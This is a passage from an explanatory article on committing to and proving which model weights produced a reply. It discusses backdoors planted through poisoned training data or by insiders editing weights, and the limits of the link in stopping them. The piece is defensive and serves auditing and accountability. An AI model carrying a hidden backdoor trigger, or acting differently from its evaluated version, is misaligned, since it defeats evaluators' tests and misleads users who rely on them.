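This is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad examples into the training data. But the defender still needs examples of the trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or control the randomness of training, as a developer or a well-placed insider could.

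### What the argument does secure

If the evaluator tied the tests of M to a commitment and the reply's proof refers to the same commitment, the deployed model is M. The test results, including any weaknesses the evaluator reported, therefore apply to the model that wrote the reply.

The link also narrows down the cause when something goes wrong. South and colleagues propose that a user who receives a suspicious reply could challenge the provider to prove that the claimed model produced it. A valid proof rules out swapped weights and server tampering, so investigators can focus on the model, the prompt and the tests that missed the fault. If the provider can't produce a proof, they should examine the service first. South and colleagues suggest such records could be useful in medicine, where a hospital may later have to show that it used the approved version of a model.

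Finally, the link limits when someone can plant a backdoor. An intruder who changes the weights after the evaluation cannot produce proofs that match the commitment to the evaluated weights. The link does not stop an insider who planted the backdoor before the evaluation, because that commitment already includes it.
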